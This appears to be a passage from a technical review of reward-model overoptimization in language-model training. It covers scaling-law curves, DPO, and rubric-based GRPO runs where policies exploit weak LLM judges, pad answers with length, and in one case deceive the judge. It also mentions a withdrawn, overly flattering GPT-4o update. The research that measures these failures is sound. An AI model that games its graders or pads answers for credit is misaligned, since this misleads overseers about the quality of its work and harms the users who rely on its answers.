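Accurate human ratings are expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 per judgment on the reading questions and $1 to $9 per program, and evaluators spent 150 hours on the study. Even at $1.50, a human judgment cost about 60 times as much as one grading by the stronger model in the price example above.

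A judge that learned from human choices may share people's biases, so people are also not a fully independent check on it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes one such bias, the tendency to prefer answers that match one's own beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

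Researchers have since looked for training methods that are less likely to reward misleading answers. *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate.

### Agreement on a fixed test set

Before training, developers can test a judge by measuring how well it agrees with a reference on a fixed set of answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this with 738 examples, using a gold judge as the reference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

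| Training judge | Agreement before training | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Diverged from the training score |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Diverged from the training score |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Diverged from the training score |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
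| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Diverged from the training score |

Agreement did not predict training results. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with almost identical agreement (86.0 and 85.9) had opposite results. Even a gold score that kept rising was not necessarily a good outcome, since the Llama policy earned its high score by deceiving the judge.

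Agreement was more informative when the researchers varied only how long an 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned. Judges with low, medium and high reasoning effort reached agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and the gold scores of the policies trained with them generally rose in the same order.

Judges with similar scores on a fixed test can also produce very different results in training. In the medical tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 for agreement with experts and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2. Yet the panel's score peaked in mid-training when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and near the end when gpt-oss-120b was.

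A fixed test can mislead because its answers predate the run, and the policy's answers become less like them during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that a judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results once a policy has optimized against that judge.

Other work has found mismatches between judges' test accuracy and their training results, in both directions. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when they train policies. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on the RewardBench benchmark but trained better policies.

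*RewardBench 2* (2025), a later version of that benchmark, found that a reward model's accuracy was a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers from a fixed model. That task doesn't change the model producing the answers, so they stay closer to the kind in the benchmark. For RLHF, the paper calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient. It advises developers to adapt the method used to build a top-scoring reward model to their own training setup, instead of reusing the reward model itself.

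## When the training judge and the held-out judge part

During a run, the two judges' scores usually rise together and then separate. In the split-data runs described above, the held-out reward model's score fell behind that of the model that supplied the reward. In many later experiments, the held-out score rose and then fell, and researchers have fitted formulas to this pattern.

### The 2022 experiment

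*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the experimental design that most later work follows. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, so its numbers are out of date.

The researchers' gold judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as training judges for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

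They optimized against each training judge in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which changes no weights. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the training judge's favorite becomes the output. A larger n means more optimization. The KL distance of best-of-n sampling has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

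### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance. Without a penalty, the KL distance in their PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d was roughly proportional to training time. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the fits were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

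In both, α describes the early gain and β how fast it erodes. The values of α and β differ between the two methods.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

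d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance.

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the reinforcement-learning peak is at d = exp(2.33) ≈ 10.3, a KL distance of about 106.

| d | KL distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

Half of the gain comes within the first 4 units of KL distance. The top of the curve is flat, and the gold score stays within about 3 percent of its maximum from a KL distance of 64 to one of 169. The peak's location is very sensitive to β. It moves to a KL distance of about 403 with β = 0.25 and about 41 with β = 0.35. A small error in estimating β early in a run would therefore put the predicted peak far from the actual one.

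The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the training score.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter training judge, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring of 100 was an irrelevant sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher training score than the sponge but a lower gold score. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole. The gold judge, whose scores are treated as the truth here, wrongly rated that answer slightly above the sponge (0.55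 against 0.48).

### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger reward models delayed and raised the peak. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single value of α fitted every reward-model size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A lower β increases exp(α/β − 1), the distance at which the peak occurs.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score. But both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between the two judges' scores. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend across a wider range.

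Runs with different KL penalties had about the same gold score at any given KL distance, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. The penalty did raise the training score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the judges. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL distance is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. PPO required a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against training score, although PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

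### Why random error is not enough

Random errors in the training judge can't turn the curve downward by themselves. Suppose the training score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of training score then raises the expected gold score by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The training score exaggerates the improvement, but the gold score keeps rising.

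The gold scores in these experiments did fall, so Gao and colleagues infer that another kind of error was involved. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to short answers. On this view, larger reward models have a lower β because their scores remain accurate on a wider range of answers.

### The same curve with human ratings

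Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar curve using human judgments as the standard. They used PPO to train several summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies were optimized more than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimization, people's preference for the summaries fell, although the reward model predicted further gains. With the most optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Each point on this curve is a separate policy, so the curve doesn't show how one policy changes during training. It does show that the decline also occurs when people, rather than another model, judge quality.

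The researchers also selected the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Human preference for the selected summaries peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

### DPO and related methods

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so there is no judge whose score could drift away from quality. The nearest equivalent to a training score is the *implicit reward*:

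β · log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability)

Training raises this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. β is again the weight of the penalty on KL distance, so a low β limits that distance only loosely.

In their 2024 scaling-law study, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of data. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with reference summaries on 256 prompts, and they used the win rate in place of the gold score.

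For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Runs with loose KL limits did best after about 25 percent of one pass through the data, or about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, then got worse as they moved farther from the starting model. The timing of the peak is a coarse estimate because the researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run.

The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. An appendix reports similar curves for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

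The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data clearly show a hump, but we can't tell from them which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference pairs that don't fully determine the policy's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting model gives the first two equal probability. One labeler prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability, whether that is 50 percent each or 10 percent each with 80 percent going to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were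 not in the training data.

### Rubrics, and runs without an early rise

Recent runs with language-model judges show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics. They used the cheap training judge and a stronger held-out judge to grade the policy's answers on two benchmarks outside the training data. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark climbed to 72 percent.

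The table compares the held-out judge's highest score in each run with its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medical benchmark, peak → late average | Science benchmark, peak → late average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% → 16.3% | 50.3% → 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% → 23.2% | 63.2% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% → 28.2% | 67.5% → 50.4% |

Each row comes from one run per subject. The peak is the highest of about 30 evaluations, so it would be somewhat higher than a later average by chance alone. That could explain part of the medical declines of 3 to 5 points, but very little of the science declines of 16 to 22 points. Larger policies scored higher throughout, but their scores did not consistently decline less.

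Some runs show no visible rise in held-out performance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which accuracy on 84 held-out examples was 50 percent at step 15, 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45. Over the same steps, the training score rose and the KL distance stayed below 0.01. By the end of the run, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and answered only 4 correctly that it had previously gotten wrong. Accuracy may have risen briefly before step 15, but the small KL distance clearly did not prevent the later decline.

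An imperfect judge can also cause no decline, for example if it overrates every answer equally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the shape of the curve depends on which answers the judge overrates, and the hump is only one of the four patterns Khalaf and colleagues describe.

### How the peak depends on preference data

In the 2022 study, more preference data raised the gold score, but the study found no simple formula for the effect. Reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

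In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The derivation treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't identify an answer better than the best of those. A KL distance of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. The smaller of these two numbers determines the gain. Once K reaches about log M, moving farther from the starting model brings no benefit, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

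This law describes how high the gold score can get, whereas the 2022 formulas trace how the score rises and falls with distance for a fixed amount of data. Because the law is flat beyond K = log M, it doesn't describe how steeply quality falls after the peak.

The gold judge, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers fitted training judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score for each training judge.

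A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noiseless, and about 95 to 96 percent when they included realistic random disagreement. For the smallest training judge, a curve in plain log M fit almost as well with noiseless labels (99.0 percent against 99.2) and slightly better with noisy ones. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. Under the fitted curve, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise the peak only about 9 percent as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

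The experiments mostly don't test the other half of the law. The largest best-of-N sample corresponds to a KL distance of about 8, while log M reaches 12.6. The short formula therefore implies that gains should have stopped growing at about 3,000 comparisons, but the full version multiplies M by the share of all judged answers that are relevant to a new prompt. Data could have been the limit throughout only if that share were below roughly half a percent, and the experiments don't estimate it. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and used no human labels, though they got nearly identical results when they repeated the analysis by reweighting sampled answers with the exponential tilt.

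### Retraining the judge between rounds

New comparisons can also come from the policy as it changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of stopping k times at equal distances to fit a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers d/k, and the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With the example values above, a distance of 20 gives a gold score of 2.0 in one round and 6.2 in two. The predicted benefit grows without limit as k increases, so the formula must fail for large enough k.

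Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond a KL distance of about 200. Later rounds reached higher gold scores with a smaller gap between the judges. For most variants, however, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

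The most reliable variant pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the 2022 prediction assumes, worked worst, because a policy that had overoptimized rarely recovered. Retraining sometimes helps only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates brought a simple reward model back into agreement with the expert judge, but each time the policy overoptimized against it again within 200 steps.

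### Which feature caused the gap

Two runs can have identical score curves for different reasons. The training judge may give undeserved points for length in one run and for invented citations in the other. If the undeserved points are the same size in both runs, and so is the harm to quality, each judge's curve will be the same in both runs, as will the fitted α and β.

Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate how a reward model can fail on unfamiliar answers. They mention seeing overlong answers in other experiments with the same setup. But their curves don't measure length, so length is only one possible explanation for the decline.

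Knowing a judge's biases isn't necessarily enough to predict what a policy will exploit. The larger reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' study was biased toward longer summaries. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the model preferred the edited versions. It preferred the edited version 89 percent of the time when the edit made the summary longer, the same as other people did, but only 66 percent of the time when the edit made it shorter, compared with 76 percent for people.

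The most striking feature of the overoptimized policy was a template it repeated in sample after sample. Somebody "stubbornly" did or refused to do something, three question marks followed, and the summary ended with a misspelled plea for help. A post about a broken fridge, for example, became a complaint that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Anyone reading a few samples would notice this template, but the curve of human preferences shows only that the summaries got worse.

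Rafailov and colleagues examined length more directly by fitting a straight line, for each model and checkpoint, to predict the log-probability ratio in the implicit reward from an answer's length. They recorded how much of the variation length explained. Length explained more in smaller models, which also overoptimized sooner, and this is consistent with length being a cause of overoptimization. But length also explained more under tight KL limits, where overoptimization was milder. In addition, the log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length even if training hasn't taught the model to prefer longer answers.

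They then added a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but the win rate still rose and then fell as KL distance increased, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. Length was therefore not the only thing the policy could exploit, but the win-rate curve doesn't show what the others were.

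## What happens to length and detail across checkpoints

To find out which feature a policy is exploiting, researchers have to measure the length and content of its answers at the same checkpoints as the held-out score. Few studies have published both kinds of measurement.

### A DPO run that kept getting longer

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tracked length, win rate and KL distance through a DPO run. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small and now very outdated model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, so people's choices favored length only slightly. Yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. The same thing happened when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts.

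Most of the growth in length came early. A tenth of the way through the first pass over the dialogue data, the policy's answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at about that point. During the rest of the two passes, length and KL distance kept rising, but the win rate did not.

GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so the flat win rate may hide a decline in quality. If the added length still led to extra wins but the overall win rate did not rise, the answers must have been getting worse in some other way. Alternatively, GPT-4's preference for length may have leveled off.

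In a second run, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. Answers grew little at first, and the win rate improved throughout. By the end, this policy had a higher win rate than the one trained with ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40 percent of the KL distance. They suggest that the ordinary policy quickly learned to write longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features of good ones. Comparing one run with another supports this explanation but doesn't establish it.

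They also found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation on the policy's own, longer answers. This fits the earlier account of reward models that develop a length preference outside the range of their training data, though part of the link may again arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

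### Four runs with a weak or a strong judge

The most detailed recent record comes from the May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rubrics for 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did two runs that differed only in the training judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and gpt-oss-120b in the other.

Before training, the researchers compared the two judges by having them grade the starting model's answers. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the majority of the three-model panel on 92 percent of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and it erred more often by being too generous than too strict. In science, it gave undeserved credit on 19.8 percent of all criteria and withheld deserved credit on 4.4 percent.

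Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel graded answers to 300 test prompts in each subject. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 24.6 percent at the start to 37.9 percent at step 250, then fell to 36.0 percent at step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2 to 35.7 percent, then fell to 35.3 percent. These declines were smaller than the change in how the policy earned new credit.

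### The exploitation rate

At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40 percent. A criterion that even one panel judge accepts does not count as exploited, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

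With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak judge in medicine, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

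A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean the policy is making more use of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly credits five new criteria in every period while the number of real improvements falls from eight to three, the rate goes from 5/13 (38 percent) to 5/8 (63 percent) only because there are fewer real improvements. In the weak-judge runs, however, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so undeserved credit must also have been accumulating.

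GPT-5.4 and a smaller model sorted the 53,447 undeserved credits from all four runs by type of mistake. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by listing two items when it required three. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer did not say, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. These mistakes reward brief mentions of many topics, which may be one reason the weak judge's policies wrote so much.

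### Length and HealthBench scores

Answers got longer in all four runs. The next table compares the growth in mean length with the change in overall quality, which a judge without the rubric rated from 1 to 7. The length figures come from a check on the study's self-internalization gap, a diagnostic based on the policy's own probabilities.

| Run | Final length relative to start | Change in overall rating |
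|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Within each subject, the run whose answers grew more also lost more quality. But the weak-judge science run lost more than the strong-judge medical run, even though its answers grew less. Growth in length therefore doesn't predict the loss on its own. The content the policy adds probably matters too, and a weak judge gives more credit for material a careful reader would reject.

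HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, provides another measure for the two medical runs. Every 50 steps, GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to the same 1,000 questions. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4 percent to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of 25 percent of the gain, but the scores in their table give about 19 percent. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

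An appendix also gives the mean length of the HealthBench answers at each checkpoint of the strong-judge run. Its scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate evaluation.

| Training step | HealthBench score | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 2,067 |
| 75 | 25.2% | 2,692 |
| 125 | 27.5% | 2,859 |
| 225 | 29.3% | 3,126 |
| 325 | 30.5% | 3,339 |
| 375 | 31.4% | 3,400 |
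| 425 | 31.3% | 3,470 |
| Last | 30.8% | 3,444 |

The researchers point out that the score levels off around step 375 while length continues to grow, but answers gained only 44 characters, about 1 percent, between step 375 and the end. Before step 375, the score rose by about 0.6 to 1.5 points for each additional 100 characters, depending on the interval, and this ratio did not steadily shrink. By this measure, length and quality rose together and leveled off at about the same time, so the table contains little evidence that they decoupled.

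HealthBench is itself a rubric that mostly rewards answers for including things. Judges without a rubric saw the same run differently.

### Which qualities rose and which fell

The panel preferred the final policy of the strong-judge medical run on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The separate ratings help explain this reversal. The table shows the panel's average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, for test prompts like those used in training. The last column shows the change on HealthBench questions.

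| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Conciseness fell by far the most, which is unsurprising because mean length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three panel judges gave the trained policy a lower overall rating, and the declines ranged from 0.74 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.39 for Gemini 3 Pro.

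The HealthBench column reports results for the same policy on different questions. Answers to those questions became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the other set, and the overall rating fell by about a quarter as much. The trained policy also lost a smaller share of its comparisons without a rubric. Among the 718 HealthBench questions on which neither majority vote was a tie, the panel preferred the starting model on 57 percent. These results are consistent with the added text causing much of the harm, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

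The study gives less information about when the decline began. GPT-5.4 compared checkpoints from throughout each run with the starting model, judging one quality at a time. The trained policies kept winning on completeness, but their win rates fell below 50% on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety in every run. They fell further in runs with the weak judge than in runs with the strong one.

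### More claims and more errors

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a language model to extract and check the factual claims in answers from eight checkpoints of the strong-judge medical run. Both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose during training.

To see which parts of the rubric correlated with this growth, they compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. They subtracted each prompt's average from its values, because hard prompts tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors. Pooling all prompts without this step makes higher rubric scores misleadingly appear to correlate with fewer errors.

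The table shows the resulting correlations. *Inclusion criteria* reward an answer for containing something, and *avoidance criteria* reward it for not containing something, such as an invented fact.

| Share of criteria satisfied | Length | All claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Avoidance criteria | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

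Answers that satisfied more inclusion criteria were longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Answers that satisfied more avoidance criteria were not longer than others and had slightly fewer errors.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem, because subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not the trend over training. Length and satisfaction of inclusion criteria both rose during the run, and any two quantities that rise over the same checkpoints will be positively correlated, even if they are unrelated.

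In the last column, satisfying more inclusion criteria had almost no correlation with the share of incorrect claims, so the additional errors may have come mostly from making more claims at about the same accuracy. For example, if a tenth of claims are wrong, increasing the number of claims in an answer from 20 to 50 increases the number of errors from two to five.

The panel's instructions define factual correctness by the number of errors: a 5 means one or two incorrect claims, a 3 means three or four, and a 1 means five or more. The answer with 20 claims would get a 5 and the answer with 50 would get a 1, although their claims are equally reliable. The 0.85-point drop in factual correctness therefore doesn't show that the policy became less accurate per claim. The longer answer may still be worse for a patient, who could act on any of its five errors.

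Accuracy per claim did fall in the medical GRPO run by Rezaei and colleagues, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The weaker judge may explain the difference, but the two studies also counted claims in different sets of answers.

### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics explain much of what happened in the strong-judge run. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into types. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2 percent of the total weight and avoidance criteria 8.6 percent, and the rest was unclassified.

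About half the weight was on specific statements, such as the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Most of the rest was on lists of items, safety disclaimers and style. The researchers argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

During training, the satisfied share of inclusion criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for avoidance criteria slipped from 51.6 to 49.6. Multiplying each change by its weight shows how little the second one matters to the score:

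inclusion: 0.902 × 14.9 = +13.4 points

avoidance: 0.086 × (−2.0) = −0.2 points

Even if avoidance had fallen by 20 percentage points instead of 2, the total would still have risen by more than 11 points. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A policy can make this gain by adding a standard sentence advising the user to see a doctor, whether or not the sentence is useful.

HealthBench's rubric is less lopsided, with 76.1 percent of its weight on inclusion criteria and 22.5 percent on avoidance criteria. The final policy satisfied more of the inclusion criteria than the starting model did, and about as many of the avoidance criteria.

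The researchers call this explanation plausible but correlational. They did not retrain the policy on rubrics with different weights. They also did only one training run per setting, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results. The panel members are also language models and may share errors with the training judges.

The way a judge scores a criterion can add to the incentive to include things. In yes/no scoring, a wrong statement about a required fact earns zero, the same as leaving the fact out. If the policy has a probability p of getting the fact right, adding a statement about it gains p on average, so even a poor guess is worth making. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, instead gave +1 for a correct statement, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. The average gain is then

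p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if the policy is more likely to be right than wrong.

Switching from yes/no scoring to this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard subset of HealthBench from 32.7 to 36.4 percent. Its average over six medical benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 51.5, but its average on tests outside medicine fell from 64.7 to 63.0. Zhu and colleagues ran each method once and tested only a checkpoint from the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether penalizing errors delays decoupling.

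### A dispute over the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) offers a different explanation for the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It attributes most of the damage to adding up separate scores for each criterion, which lets an answer make up for missing the main point by earning credit on other criteria.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter policy and three training runs per method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on the full set, and *appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set that physicians agreed on. The smaller set includes criteria such as expressing urgency clearly and asking for missing information.

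With ordinary rubric training, mean length rose from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 percent, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 percent. In a repeat of the experiment that saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 percent in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 percent by step 300. Whether length and quality ever rose together in this setup therefore depends on which aspect of quality one measures.

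The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 8 points instead of 28 when the judge was Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes only that their baby has a fever. The trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long and, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, met neither of the two physician criteria. One criterion is to avoid a referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

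To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the starting model's answers and graded them again. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised it by 22.7 points, while removing the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. These edits are more direct evidence than a correlation because each changed an answer in a known way. They show that the policy could gain much more by adding material than it would lose by omitting the key advice.

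The researchers then changed the reward and retrained the policy:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 54.1% | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up one by one | 26.0% | 11,700 |
| Same, with different weights | 25.3% | 12,400 |
| Same, with half the maximum length | 27.1% | 6,800 |
| Same, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2% | 10,600 |
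| Same criteria in groups, credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9% | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7% | 10,700 |

Grouping the criteria or giving one overall score recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording, so their content can't be the only cause. But adding one criterion, which asked the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, helped almost as much as grouping. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics were missing something important. The two explanations are compatible. Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness more than 17 points below its starting level.

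The table also shows that shortening the answers by 42 percent made almost no difference, while the policy trained on one overall score wrote much longer answers that were more appropriate. The paper concludes that the problem occurs through added length but isn't caused by it. That seems right for answers between about 7,000 and 12,000 characters. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if answers stayed at their original length.

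On four appropriateness criteria shared across subjects, ordinary rubric training lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing.

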